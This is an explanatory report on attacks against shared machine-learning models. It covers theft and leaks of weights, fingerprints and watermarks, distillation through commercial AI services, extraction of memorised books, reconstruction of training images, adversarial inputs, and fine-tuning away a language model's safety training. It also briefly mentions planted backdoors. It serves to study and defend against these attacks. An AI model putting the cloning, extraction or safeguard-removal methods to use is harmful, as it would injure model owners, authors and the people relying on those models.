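A user who has an unaltered copy of the same model can detect any change by comparing the two sets of weights, without knowing a backdoor's trigger. A maintainer can check a converted file the same way.

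The researchers in these experiments planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen on hubs. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues wrote that abuse of pre-trained models seemed relatively rare, though they expected it to increase. Later counts of malicious models on Hugging Face don't show how common harmful weights are, because they came from scanners that look for harmful code, hidden files and suspicious chat templates. Those scanners would have missed a model whose only fault was in its weights.

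## Why permission to read is enough to copy a model

Someone who steals a model only has to download it, while an attacker who plants a backdoor has to change a model that people use or persuade them to use a new one. In their 2022 survey, Jiang and colleagues write that an outsider with read-only access to a gated or commercial hub could rebuild "the data and model from the weights itself".

That claim combines three different acts:

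- copying the weights, which gives the thief the model itself;
- imitating the model by training another network on its answers, which doesn't require the weights;
- recovering examples from the data that the model learned from.

Jiang and colleagues cite *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022), but that paper is about imitating a model from its outputs alone, so it doesn't support a claim about theft from weights. The argument that read permission is enough to copy a model is simpler and doesn't depend on that study.

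### What a copier needs

Write permission controls who can change the hub's copy of a model, but it has no effect on copies already downloaded. Running a downloaded copy requires the weights, a description of the network's design and software to do the calculations. The repository normally contains the weights and the design, and free libraries such as Transformers provide the software, so the copier doesn't have to rebuild anything.

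Publishers often store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can download it in 128 seconds. The same calculation for larger models gives:

| Model | Weights | Size at 2 bytes each | Download at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly small language model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 2 minutes |
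| Meta's four original LLaMA models together | 118 billion | 236 GB | 31 minutes |
| Solar Open 2, from the South Korean company Upstage | 250 billion | 500 GB | 67 minutes |

Training a model takes far longer than copying it. The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* lists 2 million hours of work by GPUs, the chips that do most machine learning calculations. A single GPU would need about 228 years. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, said in 2023 that an older GPU, the A100, cost about $2 an hour to run. At that price, Upstage's training would cost $4 million, before data, staff and failed experiments. Upstage used newer chips, which probably cost more.

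A copier avoids these costs but still has to pay to run the model. Solar Open 2 needs at least four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, especially after quantisation. In 2023, a commenter quoted by shawwn was running the largest LLaMA model on one rented A100 for $1.50 an hour, with each weight stored in a single byte.

### When copying is theft

Downloading an openly licensed model is what its publisher intended. "Theft" here means taking, sharing or using weights in a way the publisher has not allowed, whether or not a court would call it theft. It usually takes one of three forms:

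- **Breaking a licence.** The university group allows only non-commercial use of its bird-call network, and a company sells an app built on it.
- **Leaking an access-restricted model.** The clinic lets a hospital download its scan-reading model, and a hospital employee posts the file online.
- **Passing off a derivative.** A company fine-tunes the bird network and claims to have trained the result from scratch.

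The hub's rule for admitting models makes little difference to any of these. Jiang and colleagues list theft as a threat only from outsiders at gated and commercial hubs, but a reader at an open hub can copy files just as easily. A thief has no reason to steal a model that the publisher gives away, so the clinic's model on an open hub is a more likely target than a free model on a gated one.

### The LLaMA leak

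In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Early the next month, somebody posted a torrent link to the models on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta could not stop the downloads by deleting one central copy.

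Presser started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours. In an interview with The Verge published by shawwn, he says he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's servers. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

By then he had the weights. He spent 90 minutes copying them to an online storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, then changed his download script to use that copy. A server in Chicago fetched all 235 gigabytes in 98 minutes. The torrent program accepted the files without downloading anything more, which showed that they were identical to the leaked ones.

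Presser thought the leaker was an approved researcher, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by looking up who had received that link. He had no inside knowledge of Meta's records, but his reasoning is sound if each applicant got a different link. A personal link can help a publisher find a leaker, but Meta could not use it to get the weights back.

On 20 March, a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository. In response to the notice (Meta, 2023), GitHub processed a takedown against the repository and its forks, 403 repositories in total. These repositories offered a way to download the weights, which were stored elsewhere. Removing such pages makes a leaked model harder to find, but doesn't affect the torrent or anyone's existing copy.

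Two US senators wrote to Meta that June on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the models to spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved and what safeguards it had used. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because most of the public still lacked access while any malicious person who looked for the models could get them.

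### A leak through a customer

Approving an organisation also means trusting everyone there who can read the file. In January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

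Mensch said the leaked copy was a quantised version of an old model. In most early tests by users, it still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

The leaked copy also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that its owner can recognise, but it did not stop the employee from posting the file. Mensch didn't explain how the watermark worked or whether it had helped to identify the customer. He commented on the page to suggest that the poster add attribution, and did not ask for the model's removal.

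### Stolen read tokens

A thief can also copy a private model without anyone's approval by using a stolen access token, and a read token is enough.

Lasso Security's 2023 search found working tokens, 1,026 of which had no write permission. A thief with one of these tokens could not have planted a backdoor in the owner's models, but may have been able to download the private ones.

The owner is less likely to notice a download than a change to the files, which appears as a new commit in the repository's history. The hub may log the download, but a company whose servers regularly download its own models might not recognise one more request as theft.

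Revoking a stolen token works better against tampering than against copying. If the thief has uploaded altered weights, the owner can revoke the token and restore the earlier version, but if the thief has downloaded the weights, revoking the token only prevents further downloads. A token that can read only one model limits the loss to that model, so owners should restrict read tokens as carefully as write tokens.

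### Disputed derivatives

The owner of a leaked model can prove where an exact copy came from by comparing hashes, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. *FNF* (2026), a proposal for detecting fine-tuned copies, describes developers who take an open model, alter it slightly and claim to have trained an original. Some add layers or widen existing ones before training further, which the paper calls "weight repackaging".

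In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compares statistics of the weights in the two models' attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to one another. It reports an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match.

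Huawei's AI laboratory denied the accusation, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

The accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but developers often reuse open-source code without copying the weights. The correlation is more relevant, but it compares summaries of the weights, not the individual numbers, and similar designs or training methods could produce similar summaries. Neither the analysis nor Huawei's denial settles where the weights came from.

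### A false alarm in South Korea

Another accusation turned out to be wrong. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found a similarity of 96.8% in some of the LayerNorm weights, which rescale numbers as they pass through a network.

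In The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage's chief executive calls this similarity a statistical illusion. LayerNorm weights can produce such an illusion because they usually start at 1, and many stay fairly close to it. Suppose three of them are (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) in one model and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) in another. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare lists of numbers, gives 99%, mostly because all six numbers are near 1. Correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, gives −0.5 because the two lists vary differently around their averages.

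At a public meeting on 2 January, Upstage showed its training logs and earlier checkpoints. Newsspace (2026) reports that these records showed the company had trained the model from random starting weights, and that Ko apologised for relying on the similarity alone. Digital Today reports that Upstage had reused some open-source code and corrected the credit. As in the Pangu dispute, reused code did not prove that the weights came from the same source.

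The company Naver faced a similar accusation around the same time. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers that a language model can use, closely matched one from Alibaba's Qwen. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a correlation above 98.9%. The high correlation makes the match harder to dismiss as an illusion. But Alibaba had released its model openly, and the dispute was about whether Naver had broken a government project's rule that its model be developed from scratch, which a developer can do without stealing anything.

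### Testing for common descent

A fingerprint is a feature that a model already has and tends to pass on to its derivatives. Researchers use fingerprints to test whether two models come from the same original. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared their own method, MDIR, with four others on a set of models called LeaFBench. The last column in the next table shows how many related pairs each method found when its settings allowed 1% of unrelated pairs to cause a false alarm:

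| Method | Correct classifications | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF (the method used to accuse Huawei) | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate may be adequate for comparing two models that somebody already suspects are related, but that rate is far too high for searching a whole hub. Comparing one model with 3 million unrelated ones would produce about 30,000 false alarms, so an investigator would need other evidence or a much stricter test.

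MDIR addresses this by calculating how likely a match is to occur by chance. It starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words. A thief can change the order of the numbers in every list and make matching changes in the rest of the network without affecting its answers. MDIR therefore looks for the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's. It then finds the reordering closest to that rotation and calculates:

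$$p = d! \cdot e^{-t^2/2}$$

Here d is the length of each list, and t measures how closely the rotation resembles the reordering. A perfect match gives t = d. The factor d! is the number of possible reorderings, and it makes the test stricter because the method has picked the best of them.

Suppose each list has ten numbers, which can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways. A perfect match gives p of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. If t is only 5, the formula gives 13.5. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the match is no evidence of a relationship. Real language models have much longer lists, and a close match can give a far smaller p.

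Fine-tuning usually leaves this evidence in place. Training changes weights to reduce a model's errors, but rotating the weights consistently throughout the network doesn't affect those errors. Training therefore doesn't push the weights to rotate, and a derivative keeps the orientation it inherited. This argument holds exactly only under ideal conditions, which AdamW, a common training method, doesn't fully meet. Even so, Zhang and Goldstein found very strong matches in models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional pieces of text.

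A match doesn't prove theft, because Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started from the same random numbers, even when their developers trained them separately. The test also can't show which model came first or whether the publisher gave permission. Training logs and dated checkpoints can help establish the order, and the licence shows what the publisher allowed.

### Disguising a copy

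MDIR got its perfect score on models whose makers had not used the more elaborate disguises that Zhang and Goldstein consider. The researchers warn that some combinations of changes might get past their method. A thief who knows how a test works is better able to evade it than the ordinary developers whose models appear in a benchmark.

Heavy modification can also weaken a fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several fingerprinting methods on derivatives of Meta's Llama-2-7b. Similarity scores from PCS and ICS, which compare weights, fell clearly for some fine-tuned models. After pruning, PCS showed almost no similarity, and ICS scores stayed below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores from another method, TrFP, stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

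*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints a model using its internal patterns associated with refusing requests. It tested 76 derivatives of seven base models, mostly popular ones on Hugging Face. Pruning and distillation weakened the fingerprint. A distilled network may contain none of the original weights, so a test for shared weights can't be expected to detect it.

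Adding layers changes the positions of the original weights, so *FNF* looks at which neurons become active together when the model processes text. Rearranging the weights doesn't change these groups, so they can still reveal a copy whose shape has changed.

Further training and pruning also cost the thief money. Thieves have less reason to steal a model if a test forces them to spend heavily on disguising it, even if some of the disguises work.

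### Watermarks

Most comparisons of weights need the weight files of both models. If a thief keeps the stolen weights on his own servers and sells only the model's answers, the owner needs evidence she can get by querying the model.

Answers to questions about obscure subjects can be evidence that two models are related. Zhang and Goldstein describe a dispute over the models Llama3-V and MiniCPM in which investigators asked about rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which were used for divination in ancient China. The answers helped to show that the models were related. Similar answers to ordinary questions are much weaker evidence, because unrelated language models often respond in nearly the same way.

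An owner can also add a watermark before releasing the model. She might train it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, then put those questions to a service she suspects of running a copy. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) presents SIMPRINT, which encodes a message in a model's responses. The message uses a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code, so the owner can recover it even when some responses have changed.

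The researchers merged watermarked models with other fine-tuned models, giving the watermarked model 40% of the weight. SIMPRINT recovered the message every time, across three model families and four merging methods. Several older watermarking methods often failed. The result shows that a watermark can survive ordinary merging, but it doesn't rule out an attack designed to remove SIMPRINT.

A watermark can also help to identify a leaker if each downloader receives a different one. The clinic could give 20 hospitals 20 slightly different copies of its model, then check which mark appears in a leaked file. Two hospitals might be able to find and remove the differences by comparing their copies. The mark also identifies only the hospital, so it can't show which employee leaked the file, or whether the hospital leaked it deliberately or an intruder stole it.

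### Encryption

Fingerprints and watermarks become useful only after somebody has taken a model, whereas encryption can prevent the thief from using it. The clinic could encrypt its weights before uploading them and send the key separately to each approved hospital. Someone with a stolen read token, or a dishonest hub employee, would then get a file they couldn't run.

Encryption doesn't stop a hospital that has the key from copying the model. Ordinary software has to decrypt the weights before using them, so someone who controls the computer can copy the decrypted weights from its memory and post them online. The clinic could reduce this risk by releasing the key only to protected hardware, which decrypts the weights in an area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This protection depends on the hardware having no flaws that an attacker could exploit.

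The hub's scanners also can't check an encrypted file for malicious code, and staff at a gated hub can't test the model without the key. Encryption therefore suits a small group of known users better than a public collection.

### Keeping the weights on the publisher's servers

The only way to withhold the weights completely is to limit users to sending queries and receiving answers. The senators who wrote to Meta asked whether it had considered offering LLaMA this way, which would have left approved researchers with no file to leak.

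The publisher's own staff can still copy the weights, as can anyone who breaks into the servers. Users can also train an imitation on the answers, but they have to collect enough answers and pay for the training. The other defences leave more opportunities for a reader to copy the model:

| Defence | Can it prevent copying? | What it offers after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each downloader | Only by people who don't get approval or a copy from someone else | A list of people who may have leaked the model |
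| A licence | No | Grounds for a complaint or takedown request |
| A fingerprint or descent test | No | Evidence that two models are related |
| A watermark | No | Evidence of ownership, and perhaps of who leaked the copy |
| Encryption, with the key given to users | Only by people without the key | Nothing once somebody shares the decrypted weights |
| Encryption with protected hardware | Yes, unless someone defeats the hardware | Nothing once somebody extracts the weights |
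| Queries only | Yes, for ordinary users | Logs that may show unusual use |

Offering only queries also limits honest users. They can't examine the weights or run the model offline, and they can fine-tune it only if the publisher provides a way. A hospital using the clinic's model would have to send patients' scans to the clinic's servers. The senators acknowledged that releasing a full model allows research and testing that closed systems make harder.

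## What can be rebuilt from weights or from answers

A hospital that can only query the clinic's scan-reading model never receives its weights, but it can save every answer. With enough answers, it can train its own network to respond in much the same way. This is called model extraction, and the resulting network is usually called a clone.

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to clone the model. She can use them to recover some of its training data, or to find inputs that make other people's copies fail.

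### Cloning a classifier from its labels

The obvious way to clone an image classifier is to send it many pictures and train a new network on its answers. But the attacker may have no pictures like those the classifier learned from, and a cautious service returns only its top label, such as "cat", without saying how confident it is. The method that Sanyal and colleagues published in 2022 works under both restrictions:

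1. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell these pictures from a public collection, and the generator improves by fooling it. The collection can be unrelated to the victim's training data.
2. She sends pictures to the victim and trains a first clone on the labels that come back.
3. She adjusts the generator so that its pictures cover all the labels evenly, using the clone to judge this.
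4. She trains a fresh clone on the improved pictures, again with the victim's labels.
5. She then alternates between improving the generator and improving the clone until she runs out of queries.

To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change to a picture would affect the victim classifier's confidence in each label. She can't learn this from the victim's answers, because a slightly altered picture of a cat usually still gets the label "cat". The clone runs on her own computer, so she can calculate its gradients and use them in place of the victim's. These gradients become a better substitute as the clone improves.

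The measure of evenness is:

$$L = \sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

Here α_j is the clone's average confidence in label j across a batch of pictures. With two labels, averages of 0.5 and 0.5 give L = −0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give L = −0.33. Training the generator to lower L therefore pushes it towards batches with an even split between labels. In one experiment, this raised the clone's accuracy by about six percentage points.

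Sanyal and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 labels. They allowed 8 million queries for the first and 10 million for the second:

| Victim's training data | Pictures that guided the generator | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 85.5% |
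| CIFAR-10 | Computer-drawn shapes | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Computer-drawn shapes | 78.5% | 43.6% |

The shapes were triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds, so an attacker with no photographs could still copy much of the ten-label classifier. The lack of photographs mattered far more with 100 labels.

Returning only the top label protects the victim a little. When the researchers let the attacker see the confidence for every label and make 20 million queries, the clone guided by shapes reached 91.2%, up from 84.5%, though some of that gain may come from the extra queries.

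If the clinic charged a cent per query, one customer's eight million queries would cost $80,000, and someone would probably notice. An earlier method that also used only top labels needed 4 billion queries.

### Fewer queries and noisier answers

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to steal a model with fewer queries. The clone learns very little from the victim's answer about a picture if the two models already agree on it. The generator is therefore designed to produce pictures that are hard for the clone to classify, because the models are more likely to disagree on those. When they agree, the attacker flips or rotates the picture and keeps the same label, which adds training examples without another query.

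A service could make cloning harder by sometimes giving wrong answers. Pei and colleagues calculate how many queries would still be enough:

$$Q = \frac{8}{(1 - 2\varphi)^2} \; q \, \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

In this formula, q is the number of queries that would be enough if every answer were right, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and φ is the highest chance of a wrong answer to any input, which must be below one half. The fraction equals 12.5 when φ is 0.1 and 200 when φ is 0.4, so the attacker needs 16 times as many queries at the higher error rate. But honest users could then get a wrong answer 40% of the time. A hospital would stop using the clinic's model at a much lower error rate than it would take to deter a determined attacker.

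### Copying language models through commercial services

*Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) describes one attack that lets an outsider directly recover a small part of a commercial language model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites it among the work on recovering information about a model's final layer.

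The attack targets the layer that a language model uses to choose its next piece of text. This layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a large table, which gives a score for every piece in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h full lists of scores can work out h and reconstruct the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The table is only one layer out of dozens, so she can't run the model with it. A service that returns only text doesn't provide the scores.

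Since then, developers have been more concerned about distillation, in which a customer trains a competing model on the text itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might look fairly ordinary.

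According to Anthropic, MiniMax conducted more than 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on programming and using other software. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At one stage, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps that come before an answer.

Sixteen million exchanges is only twice the number of queries that Sanyal and colleagues used to clone a classifier with ten labels. But an answer from Claude can contain a whole program or a long explanation, which provides far more to learn from than a single label. The companies also already had capable models, which they only needed to improve.

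Distillation attacks continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity up to August, lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse and mentions one case involving the company's strongest group of models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that early evidence showed new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

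These figures all come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute. It has the best view of its own traffic, and says it identified MiniMax from request data and infrastructure, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. But it can't tell how much the answers improved its competitors' models. The reduction may also be smaller than it looks if some distillers have learned to avoid detection.

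China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with AI models, which took place through legitimate accounts. A service can't stop this by blocking suspicious customers, because the conversations came from genuine customers.

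### What a clone lacks

A clone has its own weights and may have a different design. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, the clone was a smaller version of the victim's network and scored 74.3%, while the original scored 80.2%. An adapter made for the original won't work properly on a clone like this.

A clone also learns only from the questions the attacker asked, so it may match the clinic's model on common injuries but fail on a rare disease that never came up. The same gap can occasionally help. A clone of the property developer's altered bird-call network would probably still detect the owls, because the attacker would be unlikely to send a recording containing the trigger.

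Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A company collecting programming answers has little reason to collect refusals too, and any filters the service runs outside the model stay on its own computers.

### Extracting memorised text

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data well enough to repeat them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download.

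They took 100 tokens (pieces of text) from a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test, all the way through the book. The probability is:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

p is the product of the model's probabilities for each correct token, given everything before it. It is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

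An attacker who has the weights can calculate p, the probability that the model produces the right continuation of a passage, by running the passage through the model once. An attacker who receives only text would have to repeat the question. If p were 0.1%, the right continuation would appear about once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker might not recognise it.

The next table shows how much of two novels was in passages that reached different probabilities:

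| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on a collection containing both books, so a model doesn't necessarily memorise a text it was trained on. Popular books tended to be memorised most, perhaps because other websites quote them. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984* but only about 0.6% of passages from the whole collection, so a low average can conceal books that are almost fully memorised.

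The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter* from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The program inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop, but supplied no more of the story. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

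To check for coincidences, the researchers tested models on books that the models had not trained on. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, passages from these books stayed below the threshold. The method probably misses some memorised text, since longer openings revealed more. With 800-token openings, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

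Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The 200 books came from a collection of nearly 200,000, and the researchers chose 100 of them deliberately, so the results can't give a memorisation rate for all books. An attacker must also already have some of the text, which is easy to get for a published novel but harder for a private letter, unless the letter opens with a standard phrase.

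### Reconstructing training images

A classifier's weights can contain enough information to rebuild some of its training data, even though the classifier never outputs that data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this for small networks that sort pictures into two classes, such as animals and vehicles.

They used a mathematical result about networks that continue training after they have classified every example correctly. Under certain conditions, and apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a solution of:

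$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

θ is the list of weights, x_i is a training picture, and y_i is 1 or −1 depending on its class. The gradient term describes how the network's output for that picture would change if each weight changed. The number λ_i is zero for pictures that the network classifies most confidently, so only those nearest the boundary between the classes affect the result.

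The attacker knows the weights θ and the network's design. She starts with random pictures and random values of λ, then adjusts them until the two sides of the equation nearly match. The network for colour photographs had about 4.07 million weights, each of which gives an equation, while 500 training photographs contain about 1.54 million numbers.

Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of recognisable photographs from a network trained on 500. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures and gives 1 for a perfect match. They treated scores above 0.4 as good. Many reconstructions were noisy but clearly showed the original.

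The researchers identified the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training photographs, which an attacker wouldn't have. An attacker could discard obvious noise but couldn't always tell an accurate reconstruction from a convincing mistake. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines a related difficulty. Under the theory's assumptions, the real training set satisfies the equation, but other sets might too, even ones with a different number of pictures.

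The networks were also easier targets than most models on a hub. They had three layers, started with unusually small weights in the first layer, and were trained for a million passes through the data. Larger training sets and more ordinary starting weights made the reconstructions worse. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), later researchers extended the attack to more classes and to transfer learning, but such attacks still work only with simple models and at most a few thousand examples.

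*ImpMIA* uses the same theory for an easier task, membership inference, which is finding out whether particular examples were in the training data. The attacker checks which of a set of candidate examples best explain the weights. Someone who already had a patient's scan might use this to learn that the patient had attended the clinic, without reconstructing anything. Sanyal and colleagues also name membership inference as a possible use of a clone.

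An attacker can recover training examples from some models without having the weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes doing this through queries alone, including from kernel regression, which outputs numbers rather than labels. Kernel methods make predictions by comparing a new input with their training examples, so this result doesn't automatically apply to neural networks.

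### Finding similar fine-tuning data

On a hub, an attacker can often download both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights shows what the fine-tuning changed. Morris and colleagues use this difference to choose public texts that would have changed the base model in a similar way.

Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by 4 and 2. Training on text A would change them by 2 and 1, and training on text B by 1 and −2. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 10 for A and 0 for B, so A is the better choice. The SELECT method adds texts one at a time and scores their combined effect. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores selects many similar ones, and in most tests this worked worse than choosing at random.

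Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on private examples for several classification tasks. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from 10,000 on Wikipedia, labelled them with the fine-tuned model and trained a new model on them:

| Task | New model trained on random passages | New model trained on SELECT's passages | Model trained on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles into 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
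| Sorting descriptions into 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

This measures whether the chosen passages are useful substitutes for the private examples, not whether they are the same passages. In the news test, vocabulary overlap with the real data was 82.3% for random passages and only 85.0% for the chosen ones. A competitor could learn enough from this method to train a similar model, but it would usually pose little risk to a patient whose letters were in the data.

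The risk is greater if the private data has leaked and is already among the candidates. In that case, SELECT's passages were closer to the real data, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might pick out the real examples. The method also needs the exact base model and some knowledge of the training settings. An attacker who supplied the base model could do much better by building data traps into it beforehand, as Feng and Tramèr did.

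### Attacking other copies of a model

Weights also help an attacker fool a model that somebody else is running. The attacker can use them to calculate how each part of an input affects the answer, and so find small changes that cause a wrong answer. An input with such changes is called an adversarial example.

Suppose a simple scan classifier looks at two pixels, a and b, and calculates 2a − 3b. A positive result means "healthy". With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the result is 0.1. The gradient is (2, −3), so the attacker lowers a and raises b. Changing each by 0.05 gives 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15, and the classifier reports a disease. A real scan has thousands of pixels, and the changes can be too small for a doctor to notice.

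If a hospital runs the same weights as an attacker and prepares its scans the same way, an altered scan that produces a wrong result on the attacker's computer will also produce it at the hospital. The attacker can make millions of unlogged attempts at home and send the hospital only the one that succeeds. The attack is less certain to work if the hospital has fine-tuned or quantised its copy.

An attacker without the weights can calculate gradients from a clone. Pei and colleagues compared clones made by five earlier methods, using 20,000 to 500,000 queries. Inputs designed on these clones to cause any wrong answer fooled the real model 4% to 47% of the time for handwritten digits and 29% to 83% of the time for pictures of clothing. A service can therefore be vulnerable even if its weights never leave the server, although a poor clone may be nearly useless to the attacker.

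Anyone who has a language model's weights can also remove its safety training. Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting its weights, and an attacker can adjust them again, for example by fine-tuning the model on answers it would normally refuse to give. The "uncensored" models that Mir2k used to spread malware were aimed at people looking for models altered in this way.

### Results by level of access

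In the next table, "imitate" means training another model to behave similarly, and "infer" means learning about the training data:

| Access | Copy | Imitate | Infer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that return only a label | Nothing | A small classifier, sometimes to within a few points of its accuracy | Possibly whether an example was in the training data, by testing a clone | Good for cloning small image classifiers; little for large models |
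| Queries that return scores or other numbers | Part of the final layer of a language model | A small classifier, usually more closely than with labels alone | Whether some text was memorised, if the scores are detailed enough; individual examples, for kernel methods | Good for small classifiers; the partial copy follows from the mathematics of the final layer |
| Queries that return text | Nothing | Some of a language model's abilities | Memorised passages, often after many attempts | Developers report large-scale copying, but outsiders can't check how much it helped |
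| Weights | The whole model | No need | Memorised passages, and training images from some small networks | Strong for certain books and models; limited to small experiments for images |
| Weights of a fine-tuned model and its base | Both models | No need | Public texts that resemble the fine-tuning data in their effect | Moderate, from one study of fairly small models |
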